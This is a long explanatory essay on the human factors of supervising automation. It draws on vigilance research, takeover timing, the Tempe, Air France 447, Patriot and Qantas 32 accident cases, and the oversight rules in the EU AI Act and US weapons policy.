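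The experiment measured missed faults but not how often people looked at the gauges. Later studies measured looking. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites several in which people looked at the underlying information less often when automation did the job than when they did it by hand. Looking less is sometimes reasonable, so it shows complacency only if people looked less often than the failure rate warranted.

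The 1992 report also suggested that complacency could cause trouble with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable. That may be true, but the researchers tested no automation above 87.5% reliability. Some aviation systems fail about once in ten million hours of use, and a pilot who has never seen such a system fail has much more reason not to expect a failure than the people in those tests had.

In the refund shop, a manager can tell complacency from the vigilance decrement by recording how many claims the supervisor properly examines and what share of the errors in those claims the supervisor catches. Complacency reduces the number of claims properly examined, while the decrement mainly reduces the share of errors caught.

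### From the laboratory to long shifts

Peter Hancock, who ran the experiment with automated attacks described earlier, has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where researchers make people watch something they don't care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures occur in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. But they also cite a study in which people examining mammograms did not get worse at detecting signs of cancer over time.

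Several things could explain that exception. Missing a cancer matters much more than missing a double jump on a clock. Each mammogram also requires a decision, whereas a radar operator may go a long time without making one. The refund supervisor who checks every claim also makes a decision each time, like the mammogram reader, but with much less at stake.

Supervisors of reliable automation are more like the radar operator. Cummings and colleagues, who studied long, quiet shifts supervising unmanned vehicles, warned that more automation could mean more boredom. Gouraud and colleagues summarise the Cummings group's view as being that people become bored when they can't do anything satisfying and blame their surroundings for it. This fits a quiet control room well, since the staff aren't allowed to leave and have no good reason to touch the controls.

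Gouraud and colleagues describe a study in which researchers had pilots fly the approach to an airport in a simulator and interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. Automation had given them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters instead.

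#### Watching a car drive itself

Partly automated cars provide the largest body of evidence on supervising outside the laboratory, although much of it still comes from simulators. McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 articles about cars that control their speed, steering or both while the driver stays ready to step in. To isolate the effects of underload, they chose studies in which drivers had no other task, such as using a phone. They mention one analysis in which an advanced car on real roads needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

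Drivers generally responded more slowly to dangerous events when the car was driving than when they drove by hand. In one simulator study, the event was a parked van suddenly pulling out in front of them. Responses also tended to slow as a journey went on, and were slower when the car controlled both speed and steering than when it controlled only one.

Other results were less clear. A study with 30 participants and only two dangerous events per drive found no significant difference between automated and manual driving. When researchers asked drivers to watch for a certain billboard or for red cars, their responses did not slow significantly during the journey. The extra task may have kept them alert. Vigilance research has this problem in general, because frequent tests can prevent the boredom researchers want to study, while rare tests provide too little data.

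McWilliams and Ward could not determine whether passive fatigue or mind-wandering was responsible, because slower responses, more blinking and lower workload ratings are consistent with both. Heart rate tends to rise when people's minds wander, but it often fell during automated driving, which suggests passive fatigue, at least in those studies. They wanted other researchers to repeat the finding. The two causes may also occur together.

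Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate their mental demand, effort, frustration and so on. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) found that average ratings across 32 studies fell from 43.5% of the maximum in manual driving to 22.7% when the car controlled both speed and steering. With adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and the distance to the car ahead but not steering, they fell only to 38.6%.

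A later meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), found a different pattern. It combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and covered only cars that steer and control their speed but require the driver to watch at all times. It reported differences in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

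| Measure | Size of difference | Result with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | 0.04 | No significant difference |
| Workload, drivers' ratings | 0.23 | Lower, but not significantly |
| Workload, physical signs such as heart rate | 0.03 | No significant difference |
| Workload, mostly reaction-time tests | 0.13 | Slightly higher |
| Looking away from the road and other driving areas | 0.51 | More |
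| Doing other tasks, in simulators | 0.76 | More |
| Doing other tasks, on real roads | 0.11 | No significant difference |

The overall result for workload is fairly precise, since its 95% confidence interval excludes even what researchers usually call a small difference. But it combines measures that gave different results. Drivers rated their workload clearly lower with automation when they had another task both with and without it (a difference of 0.58), and about the same when they did not. The reaction-time tests are hard to interpret, because people may respond slowly when they have either too much or too little to do.

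In their own averages, De Winter and colleagues measured workload only by ratings and included cars that did not need constant watching. This probably explains much of the contrast, since a driver who can read a book has less to do than one who has swapped driving for constant watching.

The increase in looking away is the most dependable result in Vasta and Biondi's analysis. It appeared both in simulators and on roads, and they found no sign that journals had favoured studies with positive results, whereas they did find such signs for workload and other tasks. They suggest that bored drivers look around to make the job more stimulating. The result for other tasks came mainly from three groups of simulator drivers. In nearly all the road studies, however, an experimenter was in the car, and few drivers would pick up a phone in front of one.

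Designers should be careful with workload questionnaires, because supervisors who rate their workload as moderate may still not be watching the system. In one study that McWilliams and Ward describe, drivers gave similar workload ratings to manual and automated driving, but with automation they became less engaged and responded more slowly to danger.

#### Disengaged or drowsy?

Eye movements might give earlier warning. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish people who have briefly lost interest from people who are becoming less alert. Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. They had to notice significant changes in speed, altitude, heading or flap position and judge whether each followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

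People responded more slowly after longer waits. Just before the change, they moved their eyes less and looked at each place for longer. Over the whole session, they blinked more often and for longer, a common sign of falling alertness. A supervisor may therefore lose interest during a quiet minute near the start of a shift, well before showing any sign of drowsiness.

Accuracy averaged 90% and did not fall with longer waits or over the session, which seems to contradict Mackworth. But the researchers removed the trials in which people gave no answer, about 10% of them. Those trials would include any changes people failed to notice, so the accuracy figure can't show whether people missed more signals as time went on. A break halfway through the session may also have helped them.

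The researchers also trained a program to predict from eye movements whether the next response would be fast or slow. It was right 56% of the time at best, compared with 50% by guessing. This shows that eye movements contain some information about response speed, but the predictions are far too inaccurate to use for deciding when to wake a pilot.

### Missed errors and mistaken objections

Suppose a refund supervisor who used to catch 80% of errors now catches only 60%. The supervisor may have become worse at recognising errors, or may recognise them just as well but object less often. Signal detection theory, a mathematical description of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between these two explanations.

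In this theory, every decision makes the supervisor suspicious to some degree. Wrong decisions cause more suspicion on average, but some correct decisions cause more than some wrong ones. If suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for correct and wrong decisions, two numbers describe the supervisor. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which the supervisor objects, measured from the midpoint between the centres. A supervisor with a higher criterion is more reluctant to object.

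The supervisor in the earlier example catches 80% of errors and questions 5% of good decisions. The criterion must therefore be 0.842 standard deviations below the centre of the curve for wrong decisions and 1.645 above the centre of the curve for good ones. This puts the centres 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 standard deviations apart, with the criterion 0.40 above the midpoint between them.

If the criterion rises to 1.0 while sensitivity stays at 2.49, the supervisor catches only about 60% of errors, despite being as good as ever at telling wrong decisions from good ones. The same fall could happen if sensitivity dropped to 1.29, or if the supervisor approved a quarter of the claims without reading them. The table compares these possibilities for a shift with 238 good decisions and two errors.

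| | Original performance | More reluctant to object | Worse at recognising errors | Approves a quarter unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2.49 | 2.49 | 1.29 | 2.49 for claims read |
| Criterion | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 for claims read |
| Errors caught | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Good decisions questioned | 5% | 1.2% | 15% | 3.8% |
| Objections per shift | 13.5 | 4.2 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Objections that are right | 12% | 29% | 3% | 12% |

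At first, about one objection in eight is right. The reluctant supervisor's objections are right more than twice as often, which might look like improvement, but twice as many errors get through. A supervisor who has become worse at recognising errors would object 36 times. With a five-minute call to a customer for each objection, the calls would take three hours, which would not fit into the shift after six hours of checking.

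The manager doesn't know how many errors the supervisor has missed, but can count the objections and see how many were right. Over several weeks, the manager should be able to tell from these figures which change is more likely, provided the software's error rate has stayed the same. Real supervisors may also change in more than one way at once.

Research increasingly points to reluctance to respond and lapses of attention as causes of the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study in which people became more reluctant to respond, less sensitive to signals and more prone to lapses over time. Later studies using the same method found clear evidence only for reluctance and lapses. Many experiments still report only the share of signals detected, which can't distinguish between these causes.

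A refund supervisor can understandably become reluctant to object, because seven out of eight objections lead to a call that finds nothing wrong, and the supervisor remembers those calls but never hears about the missed errors. However, a five-minute call costs the shop $3.33, while a wrong payment costs $300, so a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 1.1%. The supervisor should therefore object even when almost 99% sure that the software is right. Raising the criterion for objecting from 0.40 to 1.0 saves about $31 in calls per shift but loses about $122 in wrong payments.

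## Checking whether the supervisor can take over in time

A supervisor who is willing to object can still act too late. In a takeover, control passes from a machine to a person. To check whether a supervisor could take over in time, a designer can divide the takeover into five stages and compare the time they take with the time available before harm occurs.

| Stage | What the supervisor does | In a self-driving test car | In the refund shop |
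|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realises that something is wrong | Sees a person stepping into the road | Sees an unusual number of claims from one delivery company |
| Understand | Works out what is happening | Realises that the car is not slowing down | Finds that the delivery dates are false |
| Decide | Chooses a response | Chooses to brake, not swerve | Chooses to pause the software |
| Act | Carries it out | Presses the pedal | Clicks "pause" |
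| Stabilise | Brings the system under steady control | Stops, or holds the car in its lane | Clears the queue and recovers the money |

The time before harm runs from the start of the failure, which may be well before anyone can notice it. If a fault causes harm after ten seconds and the alarm sounds after six, the supervisor has four seconds to take over. Comparing the available time with the average takeover time isn't enough. If supervisors take five seconds on average and have exactly five seconds, roughly half of their takeovers will come too late.

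In some systems, harm builds up gradually. On a shift with wrong delivery dates, each hour of delay lets through five extra bad payments and costs the shop $1,500 unless it can get the money back.

Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, distinguishes detecting a failure from understanding the state of the system. Designers need to support the two stages differently, because a loud alarm can alert a supervisor to a problem immediately without indicating its cause.

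People don't always go through the stages in order. A driver may brake before understanding why the car ahead has stopped, and this saves time because braking is usually right whatever the reason. But a wrong first action changes the situation the supervisor is trying to understand.

### From too little work to too much

After the 2003 Iraq war, a US Army general asked in an email how to keep air defence crews alert for a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, quotes the email in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

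The panic arises because, when automation fails, the supervisor must take over its work while also finding out what went wrong and dealing with any damage already done. The supervisor starts without an up-to-date understanding of the process and, if Young and Stanton are right, with less capacity for attention than usual.

The refund shop shows how large the jump can be. Suppose the supervisor checks only flagged claims, which takes 15 minutes of each hour, and discovers the wrong delivery dates halfway through the shift. Pausing the software stops the bad payments but leaves the supervisor 30 claims an hour to decide by hand. At 90 seconds each, these take 45 minutes of every hour.

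That leaves the supervisor 15 minutes an hour to check the 108 payments that nobody examined during the first four hours. At 90 seconds each, the checks would take 162 minutes, so the supervisor would need almost 11 hours to finish. This assumes 90 seconds is still enough when the dates on the screen are false.

The shop can ask a colleague to help or let customers wait until the next day. A pilot or driver may face a similar jump with only seconds to respond.

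### The first response and regained control

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens when a person has to resume work that a machine was doing. They automated a navigation task using an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. People had different levels of control over the task before the expert system failed.

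Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought they most likely lost awareness because automation had changed them from active users of information into passive receivers. This fits the advice to keep people involved in choosing actions. But the experiment timed decisions, which come in the middle of a takeover, so a designer can't use it to estimate how long someone needs to steady a moving vehicle.

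Research on automated driving covers the later stages too. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device, and less time if the situation was urgent. These studies generally stop timing at the driver's first real response, such as braking or turning the wheel.

Regaining steady control takes much longer. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel within three seconds and still be steering unsteadily half a minute later. The designer should use the longer time if the danger requires careful steering, such as through roadworks, though the shorter time may be the relevant one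 if it requires only braking.

Drivers can lose attention even on a short drive. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) had 20 young adults drive in a simulator for five to six minutes at a time, with and without automation. They also listened to a series of tones and pressed a button when they heard a high one.

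With automation, people showed a weaker attention-related brain response to the high tones and rated the driving as less mentally demanding. The experiment did not test takeover, and attention to tones is only an indirect guide to attention to the road. But Solís-Marcos and colleagues cite another study in which drivers responded to a possible collision in a less controlled way after less than five minutes of automated driving. A designer therefore can't assume that supervisors will be ready to take over just because their shifts are short.

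### Looking away: the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One supervisor sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline in fractions of a second.

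| Time before impact | The car | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 seconds | Leaves a curve, which puts the pedestrian where an attentive driver would normally look | Is looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second and gives no alert | Is looking down |
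| About 1 second | Continues to hold back | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | Is under manual control | Brakes |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash. That was probably just enough time. The average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis falls in the middle of that range, although many of the drivers were busy with something else when they had to take over.

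A supervisor who relied on the car's alert would have had 0.2 seconds to take over, which is too short however well trained she was. The design therefore depended on continuous watching, but this supervisor spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

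The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. She began streaming before the car reached a public road, so the dullness of the task doesn't fully explain her distraction. Over the previous year, Uber had identified 18 supervisors who had broken its rule against using phones, although it rarely checked the videos recorded inside its cars.

Several decisions had made her attention more important. About five months earlier, Uber had moved from two people in each car to one. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber's own system would not brake hard if that could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it.

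The car's software also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, it discarded its record of her earlier movements. The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to watch as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

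### Acting on the wrong picture: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The two copilots in the cockpit noticed the problem at once, and one said that he had the controls. The captain was on a rest break.

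This was an excellent takeover time by the usual measure, but the crew never regained control. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, the pilot raised the nose and made large, rapid inputs from side to side. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. He then read out messages from the aircraft's monitoring system in no clear order.

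The pilots now had to fly by hand, at high altitude and at night, while working out which instruments they could trust. The flight controls had also switched to a mode with fewer protections against mistakes. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds. By the time the display was correct again, the aircraft had climbed about 2,000 feet and slowed by about 50 knots.

The copilot who was not flying had asked his colleague several times to descend, and the situation improved briefly as the nose came down to about six degrees. Then, 46 seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying the plane raised it.

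The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the speed measurements became invalid, even though the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. A crew that didn't know the aircraft was stalled could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse.

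The captain returned 97 seconds after the disconnection, but he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had far more time before impact than the supervisor in Tempe, but their useful time ran out earlier, because each second of wrong inputs made the aircraft's state harder to recognise and correct.

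Pilot error does not fully explain what happened. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the previous training season, but they did not connect the event with the procedure. The BEA made 41 recommendations, which covered training, cockpit design, simulators, the captain's replacement during rest and the regulator's oversight of airlines. An earlier alarm would have helped this crew little, because they needed help with the second stage, understanding what the aircraft was doing.

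### Not knowing what an order would do: Patriot in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley counts them as two of the system's 11 engagements. His account has no second-by-second timeline, but the sequence of commands before the F-18 was shot down is clear.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire.

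Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to be prepared, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18 instead.

The officer either did not know that his order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure. A faster reaction would not have helped, because he was already acting on a mistaken idea of what the machine would do next. An Army board later said he should have stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the officer did not know how the event would end.

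The crews had also learned to trust a system whose limits they did not understand. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern, while Patriot worked in much more crowded skies. The original guidance was not to use the automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

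Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper and later worked on the Army's review of the losses, so he knows the subject unusually well but also has a stake in showing that his warning was right. Others give more weight to the equipment and how the Army acquired it. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his report, blames a "complex mix of human and machine failures". *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the two losses as a case in arguing that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

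Afterwards, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile may arrive before a unit can get permission. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept.

### A crew that coped: Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Fragments damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems. The crew dealt with the resulting failures and landed safely back in Singapore, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

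This crew had far more messages to handle than the pilots of Air France 447, but they had several advantages. They knew something had broken because they heard two loud bangs, followed shortly by warnings from the engine. The aircraft remained controllable, so they could keep flying while they worked through the initial procedures, which took about 50 minutes. They also had help, as CAPA's *ATSB*, an aviation news summary of the investigators' early account, lists five flight crew among the 469 people on board.

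The crew must have had plenty of skill, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it mattered relative to the time they had, the extra people and the more obvious failure. The failure was also in an engine rather than in the automation flying the aircraft. Still, the case shows that a sudden, heavy workload need not overwhelm a crew if they can keep the situation stable while they deal with it.

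The disc burst because a badly made oil pipe cracked and started a fire inside the engine. The pilots could manage the consequences, but they could not have recognised the cause and stopped the disc in time. Rolls-Royce, the engine's manufacturer, later added software that shuts the engine down before the disc can spin too fast.

### What accident reports leave out

These cases show how supervision can fail or succeed, but not how often. Investigators choose events because someone died or nearly died, and they have no reason to write a long report about a supervisor who braked in time.

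Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Most of those trips may not have needed a takeover, so one crash in 50,000 trips doesn't show how often supervisors failed when they were needed. If they had needed to prevent a serious crash on 20 trips, one failure would mean a success rate of 95%, compared with 99.95% if they had needed to on 2,000. The accident report doesn't contain enough information to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

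Uber had a way to collect some of the missing information. Whenever supervisors took over, the screen in the car gave them ten seconds to mark the event as critical or merely unusual. A count of critical takeovers would have helped, but it would have left out hazards that supervisors missed and that ended harmlessly, perhaps because a pedestrian stepped back.

The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automatic mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, the supervisor swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Nobody can tell whether this takeover succeeded or failed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

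Knowing that a supervisor was looking away before a crash is not enough to work out how often looking away leads to a crash. The supervisor in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in automatic mode, and she may have looked at her phone on many of those trips without consequences. Uber could have found out from its videos, but there is no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

Hawley reasonably thinks that human factors specialists are very good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with a system, but very weak at predicting how many errors will occur or when. Designers can therefore use accident reports to find ways a takeover might fail, but they have to measure takeovers to learn how likely each failure is.

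### When there isn't enough time

The designer should compare the shortest time in which harm could plausibly occur with the time a slow supervisor would need to prevent it after a long quiet spell. They should count the supervisor's time until the harm is no longer possible, which may be well after the first response. Relying on takeover is reasonable if the supervisor's time is comfortably shorter.

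If the supervisor doesn't have enough time to take over, the designer may be able to create more. After the Tempe crash, Uber reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact when it left the curve. It would cover that distance in 3.7 seconds at 45 mph and 6.6 seconds at 25 mph. Earlier warnings can also help if the machine can recognise the danger early enough.

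If the time is still too short, the machine should respond by itself. In Tempe, the supervisor had only a fifth of a second's warning. Volvo simulated how its standard emergency braking would have handled 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements there. With no help from a driver, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

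Automatic responses make mistakes too. Uber had delayed emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. A car behind might hit one that suddenly stops. But Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms at its lower test speed. It also worked with Volvo to solve the radar problem so that the original emergency braking could stay on.

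An automatic response is useful only if the machine has something safe to do. A car can usually stop and refund software can pause, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and an air defence system that holds its fire may let a real missile through. The designer has to find a safe enough response for each situation where the machine will operate, or keep the machine out of that situation. If neither the supervisor nor the machine can respond safely in time and the possible harm is unacceptable, Bainbridge's advice not to build the system applies.

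## Defining what a supervisor on the loop can see, decide and stop

A supervisor with enough time to take over still needs something to watch, grounds for acting and a control that works. Companies and governments often reduce all of this to a promise of "a human in the loop" or "on the loop". These phrases mean different things in different fields, so a designer has to define the supervisor's job more precisely.

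### From control loops to AI agents

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop to a drawing that Thomas Sheridan and colleagues used to explain supervisory control. In the drawing, a person joins the circuit of sensors, computer and motors by receiving some of the information and sending instructions back. The loop is literal because the instructions change what the sensors detect next.

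*Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report from November 2012, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It classified weapons by whether a person was in, on or out of the loop, but it counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), dates from the same month and has its own categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compares the current categories with the loop phrases. A semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected, roughly corresponds to a person in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon is closest to a person on the loop.

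The same machine can have a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on how people use it. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, a person still had to make the final decision to attack. The military was therefore using the drone with a person in the loop.

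AI developers inherited phrases like "human in the loop" from several fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace that one to three. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in weapons policy, the person authorises important actions; and in machine learning, the person gives feedback that improves the system. Someone who clicks "approve" for a coding agent may be doing all three.

### Being informed and being in control

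Wilson and colleagues object that the word "loop" blurs the difference between receiving information and having control. If a colleague keeps you in the loop about a project, you receive news but nobody normally expects you to act, whereas information in a control loop is meant to change what happens next. A company can therefore claim to have a human in the loop when somebody merely receives reports. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

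They also argue that most decision systems contain no loop. For example, information about a refund claim comes from the customer, the delivery company and the shop's records, but the decision doesn't routinely go back to all of them. They would reserve the word "loop" for robots and for systems that keep learning from human feedback.

The phrases are still useful for one purpose, describing what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. The system produces no decision without approval from the person in the loop, whereas with a person on the loop it continues unless that person changes something.

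This test is clear, but it leaves out whether the person can do the job well. Someone who approves every request without reading it still counts as in the loop, and a supervisor with no useful information can still count as on the loop.

### Six questions that define the job

A designer can specify the rest by answering six questions. One column describes an invented version of the refund shop, in which the software pays every claim by itself and sends the supervisor an hourly list of payments. The other describes a coding agent that runs commands without asking.

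| Question | Refund supervisor | Supervisor of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What do they see? | The payments and the software's reasons, but not the delivery company's own records | The plan, the commands and the changed files |
| How soon? | Up to an hour after the payment | Immediately if they are watching, otherwise when the task ends |
| By what standard do they judge it? | The shop's refund rules | The user's instructions and a list of forbidden actions |
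| What can they stop? | All payments at once, but not those for one delivery company | The task, but not a command that has already finished |
| What can they undo? | Payments made the same day | Changes to files with saved copies, but not an email |
| Who answers for the result? | The manager, who chose to pay without checking | The developer who started the task |

What a supervisor needs to see, decide and stop depend on each other. On a shift with wrong delivery dates, about five extra bad payments go out each hour. An hourly list is soon enough if the bank can recall payments until the evening. If payments were final, the same list would come too late to prevent the loss.

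Baum and Laux similarly distinguish supervisors who can intervene before a decision takes effect from those who review decisions afterwards and can change only later ones. Whether the decision has taken effect matters more than how many minutes have passed. A supervisor can prevent a wrong refund by reviewing the day's refunds before the shop sends any money, but not by seeing the payment a second after it is sent.

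The standard for when to stop a machine is easy to neglect. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the tanks scatter before it arrives. The drones might search for each tank separately, but it is unclear whether the commander's approval covers that. A supervisor could see everything and have a working stop button, yet not know whether to press it.

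A supervisor also needs a standard that doesn't come entirely from the machine. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger. The doctor may still overrule the system, but is a less independent check on it.

How much a stop button halts affects whether a supervisor will risk pressing it. In the shop, the only button pauses all payments and leaves 30 claims an hour to decide by hand. A supervisor who mildly suspects one delivery company may well wait. A button that paused only that company's claims would make acting early much less disruptive.

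### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can do five things. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the law's text as of July 2026, lists them. The table compares these requirements with evidence from this section and earlier ones.

| What the supervisor must be able to do | What makes it difficult |
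|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | People usually detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | In the gauge-watching experiments, people became complacent although the researchers had warned them that the computer was unreliable |
| Interpret its output correctly | The crew of Air France 447 heard a stall warning for 54 seconds and did not identify the stall |
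| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | People who work with a more accurate machine often do worse than the machine alone |
| Interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state | The test car in Tempe gave its supervisor a fifth of a second's warning |

A right to override is valuable only if the supervisor can tell when to use it. In a review summarised by Wilson and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues examined more than 100 studies and found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than whichever was better alone. Working together led to losses in making decisions but gains on creative tasks. When the AI was better than the people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own.

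For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two checkers help most if they make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of errors, only 4% get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 20% do.

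IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that organisations using these systems must also give supervisors enough training, authority and support.

These requirements set no detection rate or response time. The law requires abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so two companies could reach very different conclusions about the same job. Baum and Laux interpret the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system to mean that they must have a real ability to intervene, not just be in the right position. They contrast this with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" and whose wording might allow a company to comply by having someone approve everything. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled how much risk a supervisor must remove.

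The EU has also given companies more time to comply. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as machinery, toys and lifts, CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

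#### Human judgment over weapons

The American directive is much less specific about what a supervisor must be able to do. The U.S. Department of Defense updated it in January 2023 and kept its central requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level suits every case.

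That flexibility is partly justified, because a missile defence crew may have seconds to respond, while the planners of an attack on a fixed target may have days. The directive also lets people exercise judgment before they activate the weapon, so it doesn't require constant control. However, the word "appropriate" doesn't settle whether a particular supervisor can see enough or stop enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the update for missing a chance to clarify the wording. According to Breaking Defense, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

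The policy may change again. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the requirement for human judgment into law. Other governments use different words. British policy, as quoted on the Australian Army's website The Cove, calls for "appropriate human oversight" and, elsewhere, "meaningful human control".

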